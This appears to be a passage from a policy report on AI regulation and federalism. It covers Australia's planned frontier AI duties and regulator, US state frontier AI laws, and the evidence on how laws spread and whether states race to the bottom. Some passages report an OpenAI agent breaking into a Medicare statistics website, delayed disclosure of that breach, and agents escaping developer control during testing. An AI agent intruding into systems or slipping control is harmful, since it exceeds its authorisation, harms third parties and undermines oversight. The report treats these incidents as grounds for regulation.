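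The states have a strong position on data centers because they control most planning decisions. The prime minister and the heads of the state and territory governments discussed the plan at National Cabinet. They promised in a joint statement that they would all work on the standards for energy, water and land use, and that the national law would "complement, not duplicate" state planning and approvals. Section 109 would allow Parliament to override conflicting state planning rules, but the national government chose to negotiate.

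In September, OpenAI told the government that in June one of its agents had broken into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI sent the news to a generic public inbox, according to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026). Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found the disclosure too slow and its method inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures suited malicious cyberattacks but not a novel incident of this kind. The government accepted all 18 of its recommendations, including that ministers consider making AI companies report safety incidents by a deadline. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's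 Medicare breach* (2026) describes another suggestion, a crime of "failure to prevent" harm. A company would commit it if a model it developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Since the national parliament has no general power over crime, it would have to tie the offense to a subject listed in the constitution, most easily corporations.

On November 10 Albanese announced binding duties and a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. The duties would cover "all frontier AI companies operating in Australia," in the words of Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), which suits the corporations power well. The companies would have to:

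- maintain security during both development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- report cybersecurity incidents quickly
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish safety and security frameworks and follow them
- adapt as the technology and the rules change

These duties cover fewer companies than the guardrails proposed in 2024 would have, because they apply only to frontier developers, not to everyone who uses AI in a sensitive setting. The requirement for security during development matters most for incidents like the one in June.

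The table compares national policy at the start and end of the year.

| | January 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties specific to frontier developers | None | None in force; legislation planned for early 2027 |
| Regulator | Existing agencies, each under its own laws | The same agencies; a dedicated AI safety regulator planned |
| AI Safety Institute | Being set up | Testing models; would carry out the independent assessments |
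| Large data centers | General national law and state planning rules | Mandatory national standards planned alongside state approvals |

The institute's small budget is a weakness in this plan. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find qualified people to test models and investigate incidents. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would work with the institute on technical oversight. However, the government has not published a bill that shows how the two would divide their work.

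Another difficulty is that frontier developers do most of their work outside Australia. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee proposed in October that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them. The committee's final report in November again backed conditions on training, along with more data centers and computing capacity reserved for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

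A duty tied to serving Australian customers is harder for a developer to avoid than a condition of this kind, which it can avoid by training in Texas. PM&C recommended encouraging frontier companies to move research and training to Australia, partly to give the government more leverage over them.

### What the states regulate

While the national government prepares its law, the states are regulating particular uses of AI. In early 2026 New South Wales amended its work safety law to cover "digital work systems," which include algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. A business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the way such a system allocates work does not endanger workers' health and safety. It must consider whether the system leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance targets, excessive surveillance or discrimination. Union officials with the right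 permit can ask to inspect a system if they suspect a breach.

If a Sydney warehouse used Tern to assign shifts and set a dangerous pace, the warehouse would be responsible for the risk to its workers. Training the model would not by itself give Tern's developer a duty under this rule. The state law can operate alongside national workplace law because the national statute expressly leaves work health and safety to the states.

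States also make rules for their own governments, over which national power is weakest. Since 2022, New South Wales has required its agencies to assess the risks of their AI projects. In 2024 the national, state and territory governments agreed on a common framework for such assessments, but it is not legally binding. State education departments similarly apply guidance on generative AI in schools that they wrote with the national government.

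The New South Wales duty could spread to other states through work safety law. Most states base their work safety laws on a shared model, and a national review of that model has been considering AI. A change to the model would take effect only in states that adopted it. Victoria, which has kept its own work safety law, would have to decide separately whether to make a similar change.

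## Whether states learn from one another's rules

The spread of a law is poor evidence that it works, because governments can adopt one another's laws without learning from the results. If other Australian states adopt New South Wales's duty on digital work systems because injuries fell there, they will have learned from it, but they may instead copy it because a finished text is available. Governments also follow each other defensively. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) gives the example of US states that adopted lotteries because they feared losing revenue as residents crossed the border to buy tickets.

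### Brandeis and the ice plants

The best-known argument for state experiments comes from a U.S. Supreme Court case, *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In 1925 Oklahoma began to require a license to make or sell ice, and a state commission could refuse a license where existing plants already met the public's needs. A licensed company sued to stop a competitor, Liebmann, from doing business without one. The Court held that the restriction violated the Fourteenth Amendment because selling ice was an ordinary private business.

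Justice Louis Brandeis dissented without calling the ice law wise. He wrote that nobody knew whether limiting new plants would relieve the Depression or make it worse, and that science had advanced through trial and error. He therefore thought judges should hesitate to forbid economic experiments, since "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country.

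Opponents of preemption often quote this passage, but Brandeis was criticizing judges, not Congress, and he wanted "the States and the Nation" to be free to experiment. His point about risk also applies less well to AI than to ice. Oklahoma's mistakes would have stayed mostly in Oklahoma because ice melts and is expensive to ship, whereas a frontier model released under one state's weak rule is available everywhere.

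Brandeis's footnotes show how quickly states can start copying a policy. Arkansas had already passed a similar law, and legislators in five more states had introduced bills, while the policy's value was still in dispute.

### Why states may wait, or try the wrong things

Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, explains why a federation may produce too few experiments. A governor who tries an untested rule has to answer to voters if it fails, while governors elsewhere can adopt it without that risk once it has succeeded. Politicians who want to be reelected therefore have a reason to wait for someone else to go first, and if they all wait, no new rules are tested.

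Something similar happened with labels on genetically modified food. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that Connecticut and Maine passed labeling laws that would take effect only if enough other states did the same. Vermont went ahead alone, and Congress overrode its law less than a month after it took effect. Connecticut and Maine may have worried more about lawsuits and food prices than about elections, but either way they waited for other states to try labeling first.

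Suppose that states A and B are each considering a new scheme for inspecting AI in hospitals. A trial costs $25 million and has a one-in-three chance of producing a scheme that works, which would be worth $100 million to each state that uses it. If B runs a trial and A waits, A's expected gain is $33.3 million. If A also runs one, the chance that at least one scheme works rises to five in nine, but A's expected gain falls to $30.6 million because it pays for its own trial. A therefore waits, even though the two states together would have an expected gain of $61.1 million from two trials and only $41.7 million from one.

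Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, add that states choose what to try. Suppose A prefers frequent short inspections and B prefers rare thorough ones, so each would lose $9 million by using the other's favorite design. Waiting is still slightly better for each state than running a trial. But A can make B run a trial by choosing a scheme that B would find hard to use, and B can do the same to A. Both states then run trials, but neither scheme suits either state well.

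The table uses the chance of success and relative trial cost from Callander and Harstad's numerical example. It assumes that a state's loss grows with the square of the distance between a scheme and the one the state prefers.

| Arrangement, with both states running trials | Loss from using own scheme ($m) | Loss from using neighbor's scheme ($m) | Expected gain per state ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
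| The best plan for both together | 0.4 | 5.4 | 29.0 |
| Each tries its favorite design, though each would rather wait | 0 | 9.0 | 28.6 |
| States choose freely throughout | 7.1 | 32.1 | 17.9 |
| A national government later imposes one scheme on both | 1.6 | 18.3 | 20.6 |

In the last row, the national government lets both states finish their trials and then picks a single scheme for both. It picks the one that worked, or either one if both worked or both failed. A state that skipped its trial might end up with its neighbor's failed scheme, so it has more reason to run one. Its neighbor then has less reason to choose an awkward design. This gain outweighs the loss from making one state use a scheme it doesn't like.

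Later harmonization helps only under narrow conditions. A trial must be more likely to fail than to succeed, and the states must not differ too much. Harmonization also stops helping as the number of states grows, because someone else's trial will probably succeed anyway. Three states are too many if the chance of success is one in three, and with fifty states the chance would have to be below 2 percent. The model is therefore a weak argument for replacing state AI laws with one national rule after a trial period, unless uniformity is valuable in itself. Callander and Harstad find that harmonization is better if that value is large enough, and such a large value is more plausible for rules on training an AI model than for rules on how hospitals use one.

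Paying the states that go first is often a better remedy. In the example, a grant of about $1.8 million per trial would be enough to get both states to test their favorite designs. Each would then gain $28.6 million before counting the grant. Callander and Harstad conclude more generally that if payments to the states that go first can take any value, letting states choose their own rules is always better than harmonizing those rules.

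The incentive to wait for other states' results may even widen the range of policies that states try. *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf 2002) finds that when there are several policies to try, a state may learn more from a new one than from repeating its neighbor's trial. The wider range is useful only if one state's results apply in others, which Callander and Harstad doubt.

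### What a useful trial needs

One state can learn from another's rule only if the two states' rules differ and someone measures the results the same way in both. The rule must also be in force long enough to have an effect, and there must be a comparison that shows what would have happened without it.

When technology changes quickly, an evaluation of a rule can be out of date before it is finished. While lawyers argued about Oklahoma's ice plants, annual sales of household refrigerators in the United States rose from about 75,000 to 965,000, so a careful study of the ice law would have been of little use by then. The same could happen to an evaluation of a rule for today's AI models.

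The effects of rules on development are harder to compare across states than the effects of rules on deployment. If Colorado regulates how employers use Tern and Utah does not, a researcher can compare how job applicants fare in the two states. But if New York makes Tern's developer test the model more carefully, people in Utah and every other state also benefit from the safer model, so researchers have no unaffected state to compare with New York.

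| Rule | What someone could measure | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and human review of automated decisions | Complaints, reversed decisions, hiring and lending results | Few such rules have been in force for long |
| Incident reporting | Number and type of incidents, time taken to report them | The rule itself raises the number of known incidents |
| Published safety frameworks | Whether developers keep their promises | One framework serves every state |
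| Independent audits | Faults found and corrected | One audit can improve a company's conduct everywhere |
| Prevention of catastrophes | Catastrophes | Almost no events |

Suppose that a strict rule cuts a state's yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and that its benefits somehow stay within that state. Five of ten states adopt it, and the rest keep a lenient rule. After ten years, there is a 47 percent chance that no state has had a catastrophe, in which case the two rules look equally good. If one catastrophe does happen, there is about a one-in-three chance that it strikes a state with the strict rule and makes the rule look useless.

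Smaller failures, such as OpenAI losing control of agents during testing, are much more common. Reports of them could show which precautions fail most often, even if they can't show how many deaths a law has prevented. Other governments could therefore learn sooner from incident reporting than from other frontier AI rules, if the law covers incidents in which nobody was hurt.

### What breach notification laws achieved

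Data breach notification laws are the closest precedent, because they too make companies disclose a failure. They require an organization that loses people's personal data to tell those people. California's law took effect in 2003, and every other state had one by 2018.

Joe Simitian, one of the California law's sponsors, later listed "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures" among the reasons it passed. In February 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. After officials elsewhere asked about their own residents, the company notified more than 100,000 people in other states. Eight more states had notification laws in effect by the end of that year, and another nineteen followed in 2006. Legislators had learned that breaches were happening without the public knowing,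 but they had not yet learned whether notification reduced the harm.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, tested the effect of state disclosure laws using identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Grouping the complaints by state and half-year gave them 800 observations. Because states adopted the laws at different times, the researchers could compare complaints after adoption with each state's usual level and the national trend. They also controlled for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

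The design would be misleading if states had passed the laws because identity theft was already rising there, but Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft acted sooner. They also avoided counting breaches, since companies disclose more of them once a law requires it, which can make a successful law look harmful. Judging SB 53 by the number of incidents reported in California will raise the same problem, and frontier AI has no equivalent of the FTC's complaint data.

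State laws also differ in their details. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023) extended the complaint data to 2020 and estimated the effects of individual provisions. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states without it, choosing the weights so that the mix matched the adopting state's record before adoption.

| Provision | Estimated change in reported identity theft |
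|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify consumers | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Time limit for notifying consumers | −9.3% |
| Coverage of encrypted data, for instance when thieves also take the key | −11.5% |
| Consumers' right to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches that a company judges low-risk | +4.9% |

The last result is surprising. Kesari suggests that companies must investigate a breach before they can claim a low-risk exemption, and that companies able to investigate may also have better security. If he is right, requiring AI companies to report every minor fault could be less useful than requiring them to investigate and explain why a fault was minor.

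These estimates are too uncertain to settle how to write an AI law. The data cover only complaints, and some agencies send more of them to the FTC than others do. An earlier study by Richard Sullivan and Jesse Maniff, which Kesari discusses, found the opposite effect for time limits, encryption rules and low-risk exemptions. The basic result is also disputed. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no reduction in breaches or in later misuse of data, but *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found a significant reduction in breaches at the companies it covered.

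Greenwood and Vaaler's result on misuse is a more serious challenge than their count of breaches, which is open to the problem that Romanosky and colleagues avoided. They suggest that a federal law might work where state laws have not. Kesari concludes almost the opposite, arguing that a federal law that repeated the basic duty would add little and one that overrode stronger state provisions could do harm. He therefore thinks Congress should set a minimum standard that states may exceed.

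Researchers still disagree about whether breach notification laws worked, even though they could study fifty states, about fifteen years of staggered adoption and millions of complaints. For frontier AI laws, they have less than a year's experience from one state. The spread of breach laws also reduced the number of states available for comparison. Kesari could not estimate the effect of the basic notification duty in the last states to adopt it, including Alabama and South Dakota, because by then every other state had a law.

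### Privacy statutes and the failed federal bills

Broader privacy laws spread in much the same way, but from two models. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, about a week after legislators introduced it. They wanted to persuade campaigners to withdraw a stricter ballot initiative. The act gave people the right to see and delete the data companies hold about them, and to stop companies from selling it. Voters strengthened the act in 2020 and created an agency to enforce it.

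In 2021, Virginia passed a privacy law that was less strict on businesses than California's. It gave people similar rights but created no agency and no right to sue. Much of its structure came from a bill that Washington State's legislature had debated for years without passing, and Reuters reported that Amazon had supplied a draft of the Virginia bill. By the end of 2024, nineteen states had broad privacy laws, and most had followed Virginia's model rather than California's.

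Colorado, Utah and Connecticut passed their versions of Virginia's consumer privacy law before it took effect in 2023, so they could not have known how well it protected people. *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy (2021)* argues that the usual account of state experiments overlooks networks of outside organizations, which help states overcome a lack of resources and the temptation to wait for other states to act first. These organizations can give a part-time legislature a competent bill, but they may have their own reasons for recommending it.

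Some later changes do look like learning. California treated a browser setting that tells websites not to sell a user's data as a binding request, and in 2022 it obtained $1.2 million from the retailer Sephora, partly for ignoring the signal. The case showed that a state could enforce such a rule, and several states that legislated afterward, including Texas, required companies to honor these signals. Connecticut's law required the attorney general to report on enforcement. In 2024 he recommended narrowing the law's exemptions, and the next year the legislature replaced the blanket exemption for financial companies with more limited ones. Requiring such reports places little burden on a state and helps other states see how the law works in practice.

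In theory, Congress could then adopt the best of what the states had tried. Kesari notes that bills for a national breach notification law failed in 2011 and 2014. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have overridden most broad state privacy laws, but not those on breach notification. Californian officials objected that it would replace their law with weaker protection and stop them from improving on it. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, declined to support the bill as written, and the full House never voted on it.

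A second bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, failed in June 2024, when the same committee canceled a vote on it. Republican leaders disliked its right to sue, among other things, and civil rights groups had withdrawn their support after its drafters removed protections against discrimination. Preemption was the hardest of the disputes to avoid. Companies wanted a national law mainly to end the differences between state laws, but each new state law created protections that its supporters did not want to lose.

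### Different enforcement of one law in Germany

Germany has 18 data protection authorities: one federal, two in Bavaria and one in each of the other Länder. They all enforce the same EU regulation, which has applied since 2018, so they differ mainly in how they interpret and enforce it. They discuss common positions in a conference, but its resolutions are not binding.

Their longest public disagreement was about Microsoft's office software. In 2020 the conference voted nine to eight to adopt an assessment that public bodies and companies could not use Office 365 lawfully. The authorities of Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria, Hesse and Saarland publicly objected that this was too sweeping. The conference criticized Microsoft's contract terms again in 2022. In November 2025, after long talks with the company, Hesse's commissioner concluded that organizations in the state could use the software lawfully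 under certain conditions.

Germany's state data protection authorities have also had to interpret the GDPR for AI. In July 2024 Hamburg's authority argued that language models contain no personal data, so storing one does not by itself trigger data protection duties. That December, the board that represents all EU data protection authorities disagreed, saying that whether a model contains personal data depends on the model. Even a developer whose only office was in Hamburg would have been unwise to rely on the Hamburg authority's position in the meantime.

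These cases show that the authorities disagree, but not which of them protects people better. The numbers of fines and complaints are a poor guide, because Hamburg supervises the German offices of several large technology companies while some other Länder have very few such offices. Other Länder can now examine and adopt Hesse's conditions from the Microsoft dispute. But the dispute took five years, and during that time a school or company with sites in several Länder could get different advice about the same product. The supervisors that Germany has named for the AI Act could learn from each other faster if the new coordination center published their decisions in a comparable form.

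### How AI laws have spread

US states have so far copied one another's frontier AI rules well before there was evidence of how those rules work in practice. When Governor Hochul agreed in December 2025 to bring New York's RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53, SB 53 had not yet taken effect. Illinois enacted SB 315 about six months after SB 53 began to apply, and California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027.

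| Feature | Earlier source | Where it appears now | Experience with it under a state AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | SB 53, RAISE Act | Under a year, in California |
| Published safety frameworks | Developers' voluntary promises | All three state laws, House draft | Under a year, in California |
| Incident reports within 15 days | SB 53 | House draft | Under a year, in California |
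| Incident reports within 72 hours | California's vetoed SB 1047; New York's 2025 bill | RAISE Act, SB 315 | None |
| Annual independent audits | SB 1047 | SB 315, House draft | None |

The 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents in New York and Illinois was already in SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and federal law uses the same figure for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two states did not choose it in response to California finding its 15-day deadline too slow.

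When states copy one another's rules, developers can meet several states' requirements with one set of documents, and similar definitions make results easier to compare later. But a state that copies a definition also adopts any mistakes in it. New York had already modeled its law on California's SB 53 before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which was the first serious test of SB 53's reporting threshold.

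California's response to the break-in is the best example of learning in this field so far. The law did not cover a serious incident, the failure was public, and state officials proposed changes within months. The Australian government likewise began to consider a reporting deadline after OpenAI was slow to disclose its agent's intrusion into the Medicare website. Both governments could identify a gap from one clear failure, without a statistical study, but finding out whether a rule prevents such failures is much harder.

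Illinois could supply some of that evidence from 2028 if its audits find faults that developers' own reports leave out. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act in 2027, national audits would replace the Illinois audits before anyone had seen how the state's version worked. Little evidence would be lost as long as federal officials published their auditors' results.

Colorado's law on AI decisions about people shows that a state that acts first can also discourage others. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that the original act came out of a working group of legislators from many states. Several states considered similar bills. Connecticut's senate passed one in 2024, but it failed after the governor opposed it. Virginia's governor vetoed another in 2025, and Texas narrowed its bill before passing it. Colorado then abandoned its original act.

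The act never applied to anyone, so none of these states could have known whether it reduced discrimination. They learned instead that companies would resist, that the governor who had signed the act had doubts about it, and that a broad duty of care was hard to defend politically. This can help a legislator pass a bill, but it doesn't show that the abandoned rule was a bad one.

Party politics also affects what spreads. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 state policies over seven decades. From 1950 to 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had adopted it. Since then, party control has become the stronger predictor. The three frontier laws fit this pattern, since Democrats govern all three states. If Republican states ignore the results of these laws because they come from Democratic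 states, half the country may learn little from them. Party does not explain everything, however, because Democratic governors in Colorado and Connecticut were among the critics of Colorado's approach.

The most useful evidence so far on an AI rule comes from New York City. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to publish the results. A team led by Cornell University researchers checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. The law lets employers decide whether their own software is covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. States considering audits of hiring software can learn from this that someone other than the employer should decide which tools the law covers.

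## Whether states weaken or strengthen rules to compete

States also watch one another because they compete for employers. If a developer can move somewhere with weaker rules, its home state may weaken its rules to keep the developer. This competition is called a race to the bottom when it leaves every state with weaker rules than it would otherwise choose. Competition can also make rules stricter. Most research on these effects concerns pollution, which US states have regulated alongside national minimum standards since the 1970s.

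The fear that states will weaken rules to compete is older than environmental law. Swire (1996) recalls in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* that northern states were slow to restrict child labor because they did not want factories to move to the South, where child labor was still legal. Congress eventually set national minimum standards, and the Supreme Court upheld them in 1941.

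### A game between two states

Suppose states A and B each have one factory. Each factory brings its state $30 million a year in wages and taxes that the state would not otherwise have. A factory does no damage under a strict pollution rule, but under a lax one it does $10 million of damage a year to people nearby. If only one state has a lax rule, both factories end up there. The table gives each state's yearly gain in millions of dollars.

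| | B has a strict rule | B has a lax rule |
|---|---|---|
| A has a strict rule | A: 30, B: 30 | A: 0, B: 40 |
| A has a lax rule | A: 40, B: 0 | A: 20, B: 20 |

If B keeps its strict rule, A can raise its gain from $30 million to $40 million by relaxing its own rule and taking B's factory. If B relaxes its rule, A has to do the same or lose its own factory. Each state is therefore better off relaxing its rule, whatever the other does. When both do so, each ends up with $20 million instead of $30 million and neither gains a factory, an outcome game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A national minimum standard would solve this by making both states keep the strict rule.

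The result depends on how easily factories move. Suppose a factory under a strict rule has some chance of moving to a laxer state. A state then gains by undercutting a strict neighbor only if that chance is above 50 percent. If it is between 33 and 50 percent, neither state gains by relaxing its rule first, but each would follow if the other did. Below 33 percent, a state does better with a strict rule whatever its neighbor does.

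The table also leaves out the factories' owners, who may live elsewhere. If the strict rule costs an owner $6 million a year, relaxing it saves $6 million but does $10 million of damage, so the country loses $4 million per factory. If the strict rule costs an owner $15 million, the country is better off with the laxer rule. Swire therefore asks separately whether competition makes rules laxer and whether the laxer rules are worse.

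### When competition does no harm

*Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) describes conditions under which states that compete for investment still choose the best pollution rules. Oates also formulated the decentralization theorem. In the 1988 model, each state sets a pollution standard and a tax on capital, such as factories and machines. More capital in a state raises wages there.

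Investors can earn the same return in any state, so they will not accept a lower return to operate under a strict rule. The cost of the rule falls on local wages instead. Residents therefore pay the whole cost of their rule and get its whole benefit, and they tighten it until any further improvement would cost them more in wages than it is worth. They also tax companies only enough to pay for the public services that companies use. An extra factory then brings no windfall like the $30 million in the game, so a state has no reason to attract one by accepting more pollution than its residents want.

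Millimet (2013), in *Environmental Federalism*, a survey of the research, lists the assumptions behind this result. Frontier AI does not fit most of them.

| Assumption | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Many states compete, and none is large enough to affect investors' returns | A few states host most of the leading developers |
| Capital moves freely, and investors know every state's rules and taxes | Developers can build data centers in many states, but it is harder to move research staff |
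| The residents of a state are alike and do not move | Engineers gain more from a developer's presence than their neighbors do, and can leave with it |
| No harm crosses a border | A dangerous model can do harm anywhere |
| Officials know what is best for residents and do it | Experts disagree about the size of the largest risks, and developers lobby |

A failed assumption does not prove that competition is harmful. Millimet quotes Oates's later warning that theory alone cannot show whether the resulting losses are small or large. In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, Oates (2001) still saw an important role for local standards in some circumstances.

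### Whether national rules only move the competition

The law professor Richard Revesz used the 1988 model to attack the standard case for national environmental rules. *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997) restates an argument he first made in 1992 and answers his critics. He argues that a state that attracts companies through its rules is in effect selling the right to locate there. Competition among sellers is usually good, so he asks why it should be bad here.

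Revesz accepts that states can behave strategically, but points out that this can make rules too strict as well as too lax. A company with enough market power can extract a lax rule, while a state that companies badly need can impose one that is too strict. In the Oates and Schwab model, a state that taxes capital by more than the cost of services will relax its pollution rules to attract more of it. In the same model, a state that subsidizes capital will make its rules too strict, because each new factory costs it money. A national minimum standard helps only where rules would otherwise be too lax.

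He also argues that a national rule may only move the competition to other policies. If Congress takes control of pollution standards, a state that wants more factories can weaken other regulations instead, or cut the taxes that pay for schools. To end the competition, Congress would have to take over every rule and tax that affects where companies locate.

This argument is right that states would still compete, but competing through tax breaks may do less damage than competing through lax pollution rules. In the game, a lax rule costs a state $10 million per factory and saves the owner only $6 million. A $10 million tax break costs the state the same amount, but the owner receives all of it, so less is wasted. The tax break is still a serious loss if it leaves schools short of money.

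Daniel Esty, one of Revesz's critics, thought states should compete on matters whose costs and benefits are easy to compare, and that environmental damage is often complicated and irreversible. Revesz replied that irreversible damage is a reason for caution at every level of government, not a reason to prefer the national one. That doesn't fully answer Esty's objection. A state can raise a tax again next year but cannot undo a disaster, so competition over environmental rules can do more lasting harm than competition over taxes.

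Engel objected that the case for efficient competition had little empirical basis. She surveyed officials who set state environmental standards, and nearly a third said their state had changed a standard because another state's was less strict. Somewhat fewer reported a change in response to a stricter one. Research at the time suggested that pollution rules had little effect on where companies located, so she concluded that states were giving up clean air and water for almost nothing. Revesz answered that the original standards might have been too strict, and that even a small effect on location could justify relaxing them. Neither had the measure of the ideal standard needed to settle the question.

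Swire objects that officials often undervalue the environment even without competition. They cannot measure every cost and benefit, and a few companies with a lot at stake can organize more easily than millions of people who would each gain a little from cleaner air. But Swire acknowledges that the same pressures exist in Washington and does not try to show that they are weaker there.

### How a strict rule can spread

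The political scientist David Vogel called the opposite of a race to the bottom the "California effect." As Swire summarizes it, a large and wealthy market adopts a strict rule for a product, and outside companies comply to keep selling there. Once they have paid to comply, they have less reason to oppose the same rule at home, and they may even support it because it burdens competitors that have not yet adapted. Their compliance also shows other governments that the standard is technically possible. Vogel's main example was car emissions, for which Congress raised the national standard to California's level in 1990.

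Swire argues that this works for products but rarely for the way companies make them. California can keep a dirty car off its roads, but it has much more trouble regulating a dirty factory in Nevada that makes clean cars. California inspectors would need Nevada's permission to visit, and a special tariff on the factory's cars would be unconstitutional. Even a product rule may have little effect if buyers can easily shop across the border.

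The Supreme Court has since weakened the legal part of this objection. In 2023 it upheld California's pork law, which influences farms in other states by setting a condition on sales. A state can similarly make the sale of an AI model depend on how its developer tested it before release. The state still has to find out whether the developer did what it promised, because a buyer can't tell from a finished chatbot whether its weights were well guarded during training.

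The California effect should be strong for AI models because training separate versions is so expensive. Gasoline sellers, by contrast, made more than 45 blends to meet state rules for cleaner fuel, according to research Millimet describes. Wholesale prices rose by at least 14 percent when a state went from sharing its neighbors' fuel to requiring one that none of them used.

Strict rules can also spread because companies in other states bear most of the cost. In the 1960s, several states adopted or planned strict rules on car emissions when most cars were made in a few places elsewhere. Carmakers then supported the first national emissions law, passed in 1965, to avoid separate state rules. Similarly, most frontier developers are based outside New York and Illinois, and some developers now want a national law for much the same reason. Legislators in New York and Illinois therefore have less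 reason than California's to worry about developers' costs, though this doesn't show that their laws are too strict.

### Whether polluting companies move

States will race to the bottom only if they at least believe that companies will move in response to regulation. Early studies found little sign that companies did, but Millimet explains that these studies measured regulation poorly and could not separate its effect from the effects of a place's other features.

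Under the national Clean Air Act, federal officials have classified each US county since 1972 by whether it meets national air standards, and factories face stricter rules in counties that fail. Using data from 1963 to 1992, Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson found that failing status cut the expected number of new factories in four polluting industries by 26 to 45 percent. Michael Greenstone estimated that between 1972 and 1987 the failing counties lost about 600,000 jobs relative to the others. Some of those jobs may have moved to counties that met the standards, so his estimate does not measure the national loss.

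These results apply mainly to heavy polluters. For most industries, pollution control is a small part of total costs, and wages, transport and customers matter more. Duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents likewise cost a frontier developer little. A rule that delayed a model for six months would give it a much stronger reason to move.

### Whether states respond to one another

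The best-known evidence against a race to the bottom comes from a 2001 study by Matthew Potoski, which used a 1998 survey of state air pollution programs that 38 states answered. Eleven had set a stricter limit than the national one for at least one of six common pollutants, and eight had stricter standards for new sources of pollution. If competition always pushed states down to the national minimum, none should have gone beyond it.

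But most of the 38 states had not set limits stricter than the national ones. Oates attributed this to unusually strict national standards, not to a race to the bottom. The survey cannot show what states would have done without a national minimum. Many states have even passed laws that stop their own environmental agencies from setting rules stricter than the national minimum. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom* (Woods, 2021) finds that economic competition between states drove the spread of these laws.

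In the early 1980s, President Reagan gave states more control over environmental policy, which partly tested what happens when the national government reduces its role. John List and Shelby Gerking found no sign that emissions rose as a result, and some evidence that sulfur dioxide emissions fell. However, national standards remained in force, and emissions could have fallen and still been above the ideal level.

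Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet (2002) tested whether a state changes its rules when its neighbors do, using data on the 48 mainland states from 1977 to 1994, excluding 1987. They measured strictness by dividing what a state's factories spent on pollution control by what its mix of industries would predict, so that a state would not count as strict merely because it had many chemical plants. States became stricter when their neighbors did, but only if they had started out laxer than those neighbors. That pattern suggests a race to the top. In a separate test, they found no special influence from California. This is compatible with Vogel's theory, because they measured spending by factories, where the California effect is weakest.

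A state can also compete by enforcing a law less without changing it. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, examined inspections and penalties under three national pollution laws from 1985 to 2000. A state increased its enforcement by 5 to 15 percent when the states it competed with for investment increased theirs by 10 percent.

The political science blog Good Authority reports that Konisky found evidence that states compete both by weakening environmental rules and by strengthening them. He suggested that states may advertise a clean environment to attract companies that don't pollute, such as service companies. A state might similarly want a reputation for safe AI if hospitals and banks preferred to buy from well-regulated developers.

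Newer work gives more support to the traditional fear of a race to the bottom. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods studied 35 years of state enforcement of national rules on surface mining and air pollution. States responded more to competitors with laxer enforcement than to those with stricter enforcement, as a race to the bottom predicts. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. Neal Woods had earlier studied 23 states with their own mining programs and also found that they adjusted their enforcement only when their neighbors were laxer.

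The results may differ from those of the 2002 study partly because the two studies measured different things. Factories' spending on pollution control depends on old investments and national rules as well as on current state policy. A governor can reduce the number of inspections within a year, and with less publicity than changing the law.

States may change their rules in similar ways because they compete for companies, because pollution from one affects the others, or because voters compare their own governor with the one next door. Millimet points out that all three produce the same pattern in the data, which limits what all these statistical studies can show about competition.

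In 2005 Konisky surveyed 1,459 senior managers in state environmental agencies, and about a third replied. More than 60 percent of respondents said that other states' actions influenced their own, and more than a quarter said that concern for industry had played an important part in decisions to allow more pollution. These answers show that fear of losing business affects some decisions, but they don't measure how far the resulting rules are from the best ones.

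### Pollution sent downstream

A state may also neglect pollution because the people it harms live in another state. Sigman (2005) tested for this in US rivers in *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies*. Under the Clean Water Act, the national Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can authorize a state to issue and enforce pollution permits. States received this authority at different times, so Sigman could compare water quality at a given place before and after the state upstream received it.

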